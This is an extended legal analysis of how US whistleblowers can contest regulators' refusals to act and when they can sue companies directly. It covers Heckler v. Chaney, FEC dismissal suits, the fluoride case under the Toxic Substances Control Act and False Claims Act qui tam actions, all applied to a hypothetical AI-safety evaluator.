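The IRS whistleblowers had already tried another route. A person who claims a reward for a large tax recovery can appeal the IRS's decision to the Tax Court, a specialised federal court, within 30 days. But the IRS owes a reward only if it acts on the information and collects money, and the reward is 15 to 30 percent of what it collects. The Tax Court therefore considers whether the IRS used the information to collect anything, not whether it should have. Stone and his colleagues lost there because the IRS had collected nothing.

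The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme has the same gap. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a whistleblower can appeal the refusal of a reward to a federal appeals court within 30 days, but she cannot appeal the amount if it is within the statutory range of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. No reward is due unless the commission brings a case that produces more than $1 million in penalties. If an AI insider reports that her company lied to investors and the commission does nothing, she cannot apply for a reward or use the appeal to challenge the inaction.

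### Standing and delay

Even without *Chaney*, standing would be an obstacle for the evaluator, because the closure did not injure her in particular. In *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support, and the Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug lacked standing to challenge the FDA's decisions to relax the rules on it.

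Federal courts are more willing to act when an agency has not decided at all. The APA allows them to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In a 2004 case about protecting wilderness in Utah, the Supreme Court held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. They can order the agency to decide but can't dictate the outcome. In judging whether a delay is unreasonable, courts consider any timetable Congress set, the danger to human health and the agency's competing priorities.

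A delay suit could therefore help an insider whose complaint has gone unanswered for years, if a statute entitles her to a decision. It would have helped Wood more in 1994 than after he received his refusal letter. It would not help the evaluator, who got her decision in eight weeks. If Congress passed a law under which an official "may review" reports from the public, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, a court would have no required action to compel.

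### Is the presumption justified?

The case for the presumption is mostly practical. Brennan wrote that every day hundreds of agencies decide not to enforce in individual cases, and that Congress is unlikely to have wanted judges to review all those decisions. Each lawsuit would also take staff away from enforcement. An office that handles AI complaints may have only a few people who understand model evaluations. If they had to defend every closed file in court, they would have less time to investigate the next complaint, and the office would give more attention to complainants with good lawyers, even when others had better evidence.

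Some judges also base the presumption on the Constitution. In *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*, Rao argued that enforcement discretion belongs to the executive and that the courts cannot intrude on it. On a strong version of this view, even Congress might have trouble making refusals to enforce reviewable. *Chaney* is hard to read that way, because Rehnquist expressly left the matter to Congress. The Congressional Research Service likewise treats the Court's test as an interpretation of the APA, which Congress could change by amending the act.

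Justice Thurgood Marshall made the best-known case against the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* itself. He agreed that the prisoners should lose, but thought the Court should have reviewed the FDA's decision and upheld it, because an agency that chooses more pressing problems has given a good enough reason. He objected that the majority's rule would also protect an agency that gave a sham reason, acted out of vindictiveness or ignored the request. He also rejected the comparison with prosecutors, because a prosecutor punishes something that has already happened, whereas a person who reports an unsafe drug or nuclear plant is trying to prevent an injury. An evaluator who reports missing tests four months before a release is also trying to prevent an injury.

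Marshall added that some legal historians think judges came to tolerate prosecutors' discretion because private citizens could bring prosecutions themselves at the time. Private enforcement of regulatory statutes is rarely available now.

Under Marshall's approach, Stone would probably still have lost, because the IRS weighed the cost of an audit. Wood might have done better, because the refusal letter rested mainly on an interpretation of his legal right to refuse dangerous work, which judges are well able to check. Marshall would have had courts look at the agency's reason before deciding how far to defer, which matters most when that reason is legal, improper or missing. That seems the better rule for safety complaints, though it would bring more lawsuits, some of which would waste an agency's time.

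### What has changed since 2024

*Chaney* remains the law, but part of its reasoning is now weaker. Rehnquist had compared the presumption against review with the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, and one of the 1987 clean-water rulings relied on that practice to treat "shall" as optional. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring in this way and decide for themselves what a statute means. Complainants can now argue that courts should reconsider older rulings about the word "shall", but this argument does not help where the statute plainly leaves the choice to the agency.

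The D.C. Circuit may also revise its rule on mixed reasons. In January 2024 a divided panel refused to review the FEC's dismissal of a complaint from End Citizens United about Senator Rick Scott's political fundraising. The commissioners who controlled the decision had cited the cost of an investigation and a backlog of cases, according to the FEC. In October 2024 the full court set aside the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case. It also told the parties to address whether a dismissal can be unlawful because it is arbitrary, which put a 1986 precedent up for reconsideration (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The court heard argument in February 2025 and had not ruled by 10 July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026). Campaign finance law has its own provision for suing over dismissals, so even a win for the group might not help people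 who complain to other agencies.

The Supreme Court has enforced limits on review strictly. In *Mullins v. Doe*, a statute barred review of decisions about temporary protection for foreign nationals, and the Court held that the bar also covered the procedures leading to those decisions (*Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation*, National Law Review, 2026). Greer had failed with a similar challenge to the process instead of the result.

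Officials have also claimed unreviewable discretion over more than refusals to act. When an administrative judge asked the Secretary of Labor to explain the terms on which she settled mine-safety citations, she claimed this discretion over those terms. The D.C. Circuit dismissed her case in March 2026 (Howard, 2026, *DC Circuit Dismisses Labor Secretary’s Bid to Scrap Citations*).

### The evaluator's case against California

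None of this binds a California court that reviews a decision by the state Attorney General. The APA applies only to federal agencies, and *Chaney* interprets the APA. The federal rule on standing limits only federal courts. The evaluator could not go to federal court instead, because federal judges cannot order state officials to obey state law.

In a state court, the whistleblower would ask for a writ of mandate, which orders an official to perform a legal duty. California's rules on who may ask are looser than those of the federal courts, since its judges can allow a citizen to enforce a public duty without a personal injury. A court can use the writ to correct an abuse of discretion, but not to tell an official how to use that discretion. Since SB 53 imposes no duty to investigate, she would have to prove an abuse of discretion, such as a decision made for a corrupt reason, with only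 an unexplained letter as evidence.

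## Which US laws let a complainant challenge a refusal to act?

In a few fields, Congress has given complainants ways to challenge a regulator's refusal to act. Some federal laws entitle a complainant to written reasons or to review by a more senior official. Two go further and let her challenge the refusal in court. None of these laws covers the safety of AI models, so the evaluator can't use them against the California Attorney General. They are still the best evidence of what a right to contest a dismissal achieves in practice.

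### A second look inside the government

Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 2.206, anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects US reactors, to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence or take other enforcement action. The petitioner has to supply the facts that justify the request. A board of staff members screens the petition and lets the petitioner address the board. The director of the office responsible for the plant then either starts a proceeding or explains in writing why not.

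The regulation requires an answer only "within a reasonable time". The commission's internal handbook has set a target of 120 days for a proposed decision, counted from the letter that accepts the petition for review. The commissioners may review a refusal on their own initiative within 25 days, but only for abuse of discretion, and they do not accept requests from petitioners for such a review. Several appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit in 1989, have applied *Chaney* to these refusals and declined to review them, so the director's decision is usually final.

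Petitioners rarely get the order they ask for. The commission's Inspector General found in a 2017 audit that none of the 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led to one. A petition may still prompt an inspection, or the plant's owner may fix a fault while the staff are considering it, but a complainant who wants a reactor shut down will almost certainly be disappointed. She can count on an explanation, at least if the board accepts her petition, whereas the evaluator's letter from California did not include one.

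Workers who report hazards to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration have a comparable right. An employee or a union can request an inspection in a signed letter. If the local area director finds no reasonable grounds for an inspection, he must tell the employee in writing, and she can contest the decision by sending a statement of her position to the regional office. She must also send a copy to her employer, which may reply, so it is hard for her to stay anonymous. The regional official can hear both sides at an informal conference before upholding or changing the decision, and must give written reasons.

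The same procedure applies when an inspector visits but the agency issues no citation (its formal charge that an employer broke the rules). The regional official can then order a second inspection or issue the citation directly, and that decision is final. The official has no deadline for deciding, but the agency cannot cite an employer more than six months after the violation occurred, so a slow review can prevent a citation even when the complaint is valid. There appear to be no published figures on how often these reviews change the outcome.

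The workplace safety law offers more when a danger is imminent. If the Secretary of Labor "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to ask a court to stop such a danger, an employee whom it may injure can ask a federal judge to order the Secretary to do so. Workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant tried this in 2020 over crowding during the Covid-19 pandemic. The district judge dismissed their case, holding that employees can sue only if an inspector has found an imminent danger and the Secretary has rejected the inspector's recommendation. On that reading, workers cannot use the right when they disagree with the inspector, which is when they are most likely to need it.

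Any interested person can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect. By law, the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and, if it denies it, publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Granting a petition only opens an investigation, which may not end in a recall. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit held that courts cannot review a denial, reversing the same panel's decision from a year earlier.

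The agency does not always keep to its timetable. In late 2019 an investor who had bet against Tesla's shares petitioned it over reports that the company's cars accelerated on their own. The agency denied the petition in January 2021, finding that drivers in the crashes had pressed the wrong pedal. It published its engineers' reasoning, so anyone who doubted the finding could check it for mistakes. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had more success with a 2009 petition over older Jeeps whose fuel tanks could catch fire in rear-end collisions. The agency opened an investigation in 2010, and in 2013, nearly four years after the petition, the manufacturer agreed to recall more than a million vehicles. No official tally shows how often petitions succeed like this.

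Federal employees have a different right, to comment on the government's answer to their report. The Office of Special Counsel, which also receives their retaliation complaints, takes their reports of lawbreaking and danger under 5 U.S.C. 1213. It has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that a report is correct. If it finds none, it must tell the employee why and name other offices that might help. If it finds one, it sends the report to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and reply within 60 days, though the office often agrees to a longer period.

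The employee then has 15 days to comment on the agency's reply. The Special Counsel considers whether the agency's findings appear reasonable and sends the reply and the comments to the president and the relevant committees of Congress. The office can't order the agency to investigate again, and the employee can't appeal to a court. The office typically refers fewer than one in ten of the reports it receives to agencies, but agencies have confirmed most of the referred reports at least in part.

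An agency that investigates itself has an obvious reason to play down what it finds, and the Special Counsel can check its account against the comments. In June 2014 Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner wrote to President Obama that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept confirming whistleblowers' accounts of poor care while denying that the poor care had affected any patients. The head of the department's medical inspection office retired within days. A government scientist who tests AI models could use this procedure if her own agency ignored a danger, but the evaluator could not because she works for a private company.

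### Suing over a dismissed campaign-finance complaint

A complainant whose case ends in a tied vote at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has an unusually strong right to go to court, under 52 U.S.C. 30109(a)(8). The FEC has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it takes four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty. Commissioners often split three to three along party lines, which usually ends the case.

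A person can file a signed and sworn complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), alleging, for example, that a political group hid its donors. If the commission dismisses the complaint, she has 60 days to sue it in the federal district court in Washington. She can also sue if the commission has not acted within 120 days. The judge decides whether the dismissal or delay was "contrary to law". Under *Orloski v. FEC*, a 1986 D.C. Circuit case, a dismissal is contrary to law if the commission misread the statute or made an arbitrary decision. When the commissioners have split, the judge examines the reasons of those who voted against proceeding, because their votes ended the case.

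If the complainant wins, the judge can direct the commission to comply with the ruling within 30 days. The commission may dismiss the complaint again for a better reason. But if it does nothing, she can sue the alleged violator in her own name for the violation she reported. She does not need the commission's permission, and no official can take the case away from her on the ground that the government has other priorities.

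She also needs standing, which the Supreme Court made easier to show in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters had complained that a pro-Israel lobbying organisation should register as a political committee and disclose its finances. The Court held that the voters had suffered a concrete injury because they lacked information that, on their reading, the statute required the organisation to publish. This reasoning would help a customer or journalist who wanted a safety report that a frontier developer had failed to publish. It would help the evaluator less, because she already knows that nobody ran the tests.

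The commission's lawyers also relied on *Chaney* in *Akins*. Justice Stephen Breyer answered that *Chaney* concerned the ordinary rules for suing agencies, but the campaign-finance statute "explicitly indicates the contrary". For the next twenty years, complainants could reasonably think Congress had settled the question in their favour.

### How the D.C. Circuit narrowed the right

In 2018 the D.C. Circuit considered the FEC's dismissal of a complaint against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a group that had spent money on the 2010 elections. The FEC's staff had recommended an investigation, but the commissioners split. Those who voted against it said that the group no longer existed and had no money, and that the case raised novel legal questions. Two of the three judges held that a court cannot review a decision based on such reasons, because the statute's "contrary to law"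 standard requires some law to measure the decision against, and the statute does not specify how the FEC should use its resources.

In 2019, the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. FEC*. One opinion from the refusal noted a 2007 policy statement in which the FEC described any dismissal for lack of a majority as an exercise of prosecutorial discretion. A complainant could therefore lose judicial review even if no commissioner had weighed the cost of an investigation. The court left exceptions, including one for a refusal based entirely on an interpretation of the statute.

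Commissioners could avoid that exception fairly easily, as a 2021 case showed. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) had accused New Models, a defunct non-profit, of acting as an unregistered political committee by giving money to super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The controlling commissioners wrote a long legal analysis of why New Models was not a political committee. They added that they were also dismissing the case "in exercise of our prosecutorial discretion", according to *FEC's Prosecutorial Discretion Deemed Unreviewable by DC Circuit Again* (2021). The DC Circuit panel held, two to one, that this phrase put the whole decision beyond review.

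Judge Patricia Millett dissented. CREW's (2021) rehearing petition quoted her objection that commissioners could now escape review by "tacking a cursory reference to prosecutorial discretion" onto a decision about the law. The full court denied the petition in December 2022. Judge Neomi Rao, who had written the panel's opinion, answered Millett in a concurrence that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Divided D.C. Circuit Reaffirms F.E.C.'s Enforcement Discretion* (2022) quotes at length. Rao wrote that the commissioners had relied on discretion as an independent reason, regardless of how many pages they gave each reason, and that courts cannot single out the legal questions in an unreviewable decision for review. She attributed any difficulty in getting the FEC to enforce the law to Congress's choice to give it six members.

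The 2018 ruling is easier to defend than the 2021 one. Pursuing a group that has no money and no longer exists achieves little, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess an agency's decision not to. In the 2021 case, however, the New Models commissioners had given a full legal argument that a court could have checked, and they would presumably have applied it to the next group too. Under Rao's rule, commissioners can avoid review of such an argument by adding a sentence that cites prosecutorial discretion.

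The End Citizens United case, which the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear, shows most clearly the difference that sentence makes. The group had filed two complaints in 2018 about Senator Rick Scott's campaign and a super PAC, and the commissioners split three to three on both in May 2021. They dismissed one as a matter of discretion, and the panel refused to review that dismissal. They dismissed the other because they saw no reason to believe anyone had broken the law, and the panel examined their reasons and upheld them, according to the FEC. Both complaints came from the same group and went to the same vote, so only the commissioners' choice of reason explains why the court would review one dismissal and not the other.

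In its brief to the full court, the FEC (2024) defended discretion as a reasonable part of a bipartisan process and argued that the earlier rulings left *Orloski* intact. During nearly three hours of argument, several judges were sceptical of the court's precedents, while others asked whether the group had standing, according to a Law360 report that End Citizens United reposted. A Volokh Conspiracy post raises the possibility that the court has taken so long to rule because no majority can agree on a rationale. At least one other complainant's appeal has been on hold since 2024 pending the result.

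### When complainants reach the violator

Few complainants have got as far as suing the violator. CREW did so against American Action Network, a conservative group that had paid for advertisements in the 2010 elections. CREW complained in 2012, and the commission dismissed the complaint after a split vote. In 2016 Judge Christopher Cooper ruled that the dismissal was contrary to law. The commission dismissed the complaint a second time, and in 2018 Cooper ruled against it again. The commission did not respond within 30 days, so CREW sued the group. In 2022 Cooper dismissed the lawsuit because of the intervening New Models ruling. The commissioners had mentioned discretion in their reasons for the second dismissal, so he concluded that he should never have reviewed those reasons.

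The D.C. Circuit has also made it easier for the commission to comply with a judge's order. In Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee (2024), the court held that the commission satisfies an order to act by holding a vote, even if the vote is a tie. A tie can therefore both end the commission's case and prevent the complainant from bringing her own.

The commission has since lost the ability to vote on cases. It has lacked a quorum since May 2025, and only two of its six seats are now filled. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that its backlog had grown in a year from 154 cases to 307, and that it had not resolved any enforcement cases since losing its quorum, compared with 180 closed in the 12 months before. When two members of Congress asked it in July 2026 to help ensure that AI chatbots did not mislead voters, a commissioner replied that the commission could not proceed.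 By December the gap had lasted 19 months, the longest in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

A commission that cannot vote will miss the 120-day mark in every new case, which allows the complainant to sue the commission. The commission needs four votes to authorise its lawyers to defend such a suit. If she wins a ruling that the delay was unlawful, she should be free to sue the violator, because the commission cannot comply with an order to act. But the D.C. Circuit held in 1986 that missing the 120 days does not prove the delay unlawful, and a judge might well hesitate to blame an agency for vacancies that only the president and the Senate can fill.

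She also has to pay for a lawsuit, and she may be short of time. According to an internal report cited in UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, 95 of the pending cases are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court.

The Supreme Court has recently been hostile to judges who set deadlines for agencies. In 2026 three Democratic Senate candidates asked the Federal Communications Commission to review a notice that gave party committees cheaper broadcast advertising. After the commission did nothing for months, an appeals court ordered it to act by 9 October. The Supreme Court overturned the order, writing that the separation of powers does not let judges "meddle in the workings of a coordinate branch", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court sides with Republicans in dispute over cost of campaign ads* (2026). The statute in that case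 made complainants wait for the commission's decision before suing, whereas campaign-finance law expressly allows a judge to set a 30-day limit. The Supreme Court's ruling is therefore a warning mainly for people who sue over delay under laws without such a clause.

### A fresh trial over a toxic chemical

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act gives petitioners a stronger right than campaign-finance law does, because the judge decides the question de novo. Anyone can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to start making a rule about a chemical. The EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses that deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue in a federal district court.

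A petitioner who wants a new rule restricting a chemical then gets a trial. She must prove that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, and the judge may not consider what the restriction would cost. The judge hears experts and gives no weight to the EPA's earlier opinion. If she succeeds, the judge must order the EPA to begin making a rule, but the EPA decides what it will require.

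Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a judge may let the EPA postpone the action a petitioner requested, but only after finding that the risk is smaller than those the agency is already acting on and that it lacks the resources to do both. In enforcement cases, judges usually assume that an agency has good reasons of this kind for not acting.

The right is limited to rules. It would not help someone who wanted the EPA to punish one factory, and the evaluator's complaint is closer to that kind of request. The environmental laws that let citizens sue a polluter are a separate route. An insider could use a law like section 21 to ask for a rule requiring every frontier developer to run a certain test, but not for a penalty against the company that skipped it.

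### The fluoride case

Congress passed the act in 1976, but no petition reached trial until 2020. That petition, filed in 2016 by Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and others, asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water. American utilities have added it since 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and more than three-quarters of the population drinks fluoridated water. The federal health department recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre, while the EPA permits up to 4.0 under a different statute. The petitioners argued that even the recommended amount could harm children's developing brains.

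The EPA denied the petition in 2017, and the groups sued in San Francisco. Judge Edward Chen first had to settle how this largely untested procedure worked. The EPA argued that petitioners must assess every use of a chemical, not just the one they object to, which would have been nearly impossible for fluoride because it has so many uses. It also argued that the trial should be limited to the evidence in the petition. Chen rejected both arguments and held a seven-day trial without a jury in June 2020.

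Chen then declined to rule because he wanted to see a forthcoming review of the studies on fluoride and the brain by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. The two sides had agreed not to rely on an unfinished version of the review at the trial. He paused the case for about a year and a half, and when both sides later asked him to decide it on the evidence from 2020, he refused. The second trial took place in early 2024, and the final report came out that August.

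Chen ruled for the groups on 24 September 2024. He followed the steps of a standard chemical risk assessment, which requires a margin between the amount that causes harm and the amount people are exposed to. Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits* reports one estimate he relied on, that a child loses one IQ point for every 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of the mother's urine during pregnancy. The median for pregnant women in the United States was about 0.8 milligrams per litre. He also tested an assumption more favourable to the EPA, that harm begins only at 4 milligrams per litre of water. The EPA's usual tenfold margin would then put the safe level at 0.4, below the 0.7 in the water Americans drink.

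The evidence was weaker at the amounts Americans typically drink. The federal report found, with moderate confidence, that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the recommended amount, was linked to lower IQ, and it called for more research on lower exposures. The American Academy of Pediatrics was among those who questioned the report's validity, according to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* (National Law Review, 2026). Chen acknowledged that he could not be certain fluoridated water caused harm, but under the statute he had to decide only whether the risk was unreasonable, and he concluded that it was. He let the EPA choose its response but did not allow it to ignore the risk. No court had ever ordered the EPA to start restricting a chemical in this way after the agency had refused a petition.

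The EPA appealed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration continued the appeal. The agency argued that Chen had taken over the case from the parties, that he should not have admitted evidence beyond the petition, and that the groups lacked standing. According to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling* (2025), its standing argument was that the only relevant plaintiff's water contained natural fluoride, so a ban on adding more would not help her. The EPA did not challenge Chen's scientific findings.

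On 21 May 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel set the ruling aside in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The panel held that a judge must decide the case the parties present, and that Chen had abused his discretion by waiting for a report the parties had agreed to do without and then refusing to rule on the evidence from the first trial. It sent the case back for him to decide on that evidence alone and to reconsider standing. It did not decide whether fluoride is dangerous. Because both sides had gone beyond the petition at the first trial, the panel let that evidence stand, but it did not settle whether section 21 always allows such evidence. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent.

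The groups asked for a rehearing. They pointed out that the EPA had never raised this objection in Chen's court and had itself called the federal report "indisputably central", according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling* from tdefender, an outlet that campaigns against fluoridation. In August they asked the Supreme Court to give them until 19 October 2026 to decide whether to appeal there. Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) explains that they were still waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence of standing Chen could consider.

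Ten years after the petition, the EPA is under no court order to make a rule. Judge Chen caused part of the delay, since he could have ruled in 2020, though the groups might have lost. But the Ninth Circuit's solution is odd for a statute about present risks, because it requires him to judge a chemical that people drink today without considering the largest review of its effects. This would be a worse problem for AI, because a judge who had to decide in 2026 whether a model was safe, using evidence from 2020, would be examining a system that hardly anyone still used.

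The ruling had effects even though it did not stand. The same outlet counts more than 80 communities, including the states of Utah and Florida, that have voted to end fluoridation since September 2024. A public trial had tested the evidence and produced a reasoned finding that local officials could act on without waiting for the EPA.

The routes differ most in who has the final say and in what a successful complainant can get.

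| Route | Who decides | Standard | Time taken | Most a complainant can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety petition (10 CFR 2.206) | A director at the regulator | The director's judgment; commissioners may check for abuse of discretion | No fixed deadline; target of 120 days for a proposed decision | An order against the plant; none from 38 petitions in 2013–2016 |
| Review of a refusal to inspect or cite a workplace | A regional official of the same agency | Whether there are reasonable grounds to inspect, or a violation to cite | No deadline, but citations must come within six months of the violation | An inspection or a citation |
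| Vehicle-defect petition | The vehicle safety regulator | The agency's judgment of the technical evidence | 120 days by law; more than a year in the Tesla case | An investigation, which may lead to a recall |
| Federal employee's comments (5 U.S.C. 1213) | The Special Counsel, after the accused agency investigates itself | Whether the agency's findings appear reasonable | 45 days, then 60 or more for the agency, then 15 to comment | Public criticism of the agency, sent to the president and Congress |
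| Campaign-finance dismissal suit | A federal district judge | Whether the dismissal or delay was contrary to law; no review if the commissioners invoked discretion | Suit possible after 120 days; ten years in CREW's case against American Action Network | An order to the commission, then a suit against the violator |
| Toxic chemical petition (section 21) | A federal district judge, at a trial | Unreasonable risk, decided de novo | 90 days for the EPA; ten years so far in the fluoride case | An order to start making a rule |

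## When can a whistleblower take the company to court without the regulator?

A complainant who sues a regulator can usually win only a new decision from the same regulator. A few US laws let a private person sue the company instead, even when the regulator has refused to act. The main ones are the False Claims Act, which covers fraud on the government, the environmental laws that allow citizen suits, and California's Private Attorneys General Act, which covers breaches of the state's Labor Code. None of them lets the evaluator sue merely because her company skipped safety tests. She may have a case if the company lied to a government customer about the tests.

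### A lawsuit in the government's name

A company violates the False Claims Act if it knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the federal government or knowingly uses a false record material to such a claim. The company then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The Attorney General can sue under the act, and so can a private person, called a relator, by bringing a qui tam action on the government's behalf.

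The relator first files her complaint in federal court under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the company. She gives the government a copy and her evidence. Government lawyers have 60 days to investigate and can ask the judge for more time if they have good cause. They often do, so a case can stay secret for years. The company does not have to respond until 20 days after the judge unseals the complaint and the relator serves it, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *31 U.S. Code § 3730* (2018).

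The act also provides that the Attorney General "diligently shall investigate" violations, according to the official text on GovInfo. Judges rarely enforce such wording, but the procedure here gives it some force because the government has to tell a court whether it will take over the case. The California Attorney General, by contrast, could close the evaluator's file without telling anyone but her.

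If the government joins the case, it takes primary responsibility for the lawsuit and the relator has a secondary role. If it declines, she can conduct the case herself, though the government can still join later if it shows good cause. She receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government joins and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't, plus reasonable legal costs, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025).

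Suppose a developer falsely certifies that it has tested a model and sells a federal agency $4 million of access to it, and a court finds that the untested model was worth nothing to the agency. Damages would be three times the loss, or $12 million, not counting penalties. If the government joined the case and they won, the whistleblower would get between $1.8 million and $3 million. If the government declined to join and she won without it, she would get between $3 million and $3.6 million, and the government would keep at least $8.4 million.

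Some relators get nothing even when the company pays. The defence contractor Kellogg, Brown & Root settled with the government for nearly $14 million in 2022, but the settlement left out the claims of one whistleblower, Bud Conyers. In May 2026 an appeals court confirmed that his estate was owed neither a share nor legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *KBR Defeats Whistleblower’s Challenge to Attorneys’ Fees Ruling* (2026). The act also bars suits that copy an earlier one. It bars suits based on information that is already public too, unless the relator is an original source of that information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*.

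The evaluator would probably lack standing to sue a regulator in federal court, but she would not have that problem as a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that the act in effect assigns a relator part of the government's claim. She can therefore rely on the government's loss and does not need an injury of her own.

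### When the government declines

If the government declines a qui tam case, the relator can continue it alone, whereas a dismissal ends it. The government often declines cases and appears to dismiss them rarely. At a court hearing in December 2025, Judge Federico Moreno said the government leaves more than 80 percent of qui tam suits to the relator, according to Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Argument On False Claims Act Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2025). That figure was a remark from the bench, and it probably overstates how many relators continue, because some give up once they have to pay for the case themselves.

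The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* include the money from both kinds of case. The figures below are settlements and judgments in qui tam cases for each fiscal year, which ends on 30 September.

| Period | Government joined or otherwise pursued the case | Government declined | Declined cases as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $807 million | $1,199 million | 60% |
| 2023 | $2,029 million | $500 million | 20% |
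| 2024 | $2,318 million | $312 million | 12% |
| 2025 | $3,052 million | $2,288 million | 43% |
| Since October 1986 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion | 13% |

A few very large cases cause most of the swings. In 2022 the drug company Biogen agreed to pay $900 million to settle a suit that a former employee, Michael Bawduniak, had filed ten years earlier and fought without the government. The 2025 figure includes two trial verdicts that relators won alone, of $1.6 billion over the marketing of prescription drugs and $289 million over generic drug prices, according to *Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report*. Without them, declined cases would have brought in about $400 million, similar to the two years before.

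The larger verdict may not survive appeal. The government had collected none of it by January 2026 because Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen had appealed, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026). In August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several errors and that the case should be reconsidered, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. Relators' awards depend on what the government collects, and awards in declined cases came to only $44 million in 2025.

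The long-run share of 13 percent probably reflects both the government's skill at picking strong cases and the disadvantage relators face without its investigators and lawyers, but the statistics cannot separate the two. A refusal by government lawyers is still weak evidence that a claim is worthless, since some declined claims have led to jury verdicts or settlements of hundreds of millions of dollars.

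Relators filed a record 1,297 new suits in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The department's statistics don't separately list cases it dismissed over a relator's objection, and nobody can work out from them what share of relators' suits the government later ends.

### When the government dismisses

Under 31 U.S.C. 3730(c)(2)(A), the government may dismiss a qui tam action over the whistleblower's objections if it notifies her of its motion and the court gives her an opportunity for a hearing. The provision does not specify what the government must prove at the hearing, and appeals courts disagreed about this until the Supreme Court decided *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* in 2023.

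Jesse Polansky was a doctor who had worked for a company that advised hospitals on billing Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In 2012 he sued the company, alleging that it helped hospitals charge for inpatient care when patients should have been treated as outpatients. The government declined to join. In 2019 it decided the case was no longer worth the burden and asked the court to dismiss it.

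The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the government. Under Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, the government can dismiss a case only after joining it, but it can join for that purpose years after declining to do so. The judge then applies Rule 41(a), the ordinary rule for plaintiffs who want to drop their own lawsuits, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States, ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc*.

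The rule normally protects defendants from a plaintiff who drops a case at a convenient moment. In a qui tam case the judge must also consider the relator, who may have spent a great deal on the lawsuit (LexBlog, 2023). But Kagan wrote that the government's motion to dismiss will satisfy the rule "in all but the most exceptional cases". According to BakerHostetler's *SCOTUS Majority Affirms the DOJ's Ability to Dismiss Whistleblower Cases*, a judge should grant the motion if the government offers a "reasonable argument" that the burdens of continuing outweigh the benefits. Kagan added that this holds even if the relator has a credible argument to the contrary.

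She may not get to present evidence either. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of a case against a hospital company even though the trial judge had refused the relator an evidentiary hearing, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Dust Settles* (2025). In *United States ex rel. John Doe v. Credit Suisse AG* (2024), the Fourth Circuit rejected a relator's complaint that he had never had any hearing, because it found both sides' written arguments sufficient.

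Brook Jackson's case is the most like the evaluator's. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company running three sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, hired Jackson to oversee testing there. She reported breaches of the trial's rules to her supervisors and recommended pausing enrolment. About two weeks into the job she took her concerns to the FDA, and Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit". She sued Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor, alleging that if officials had known about the problems, the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine and the government would not have bought it.

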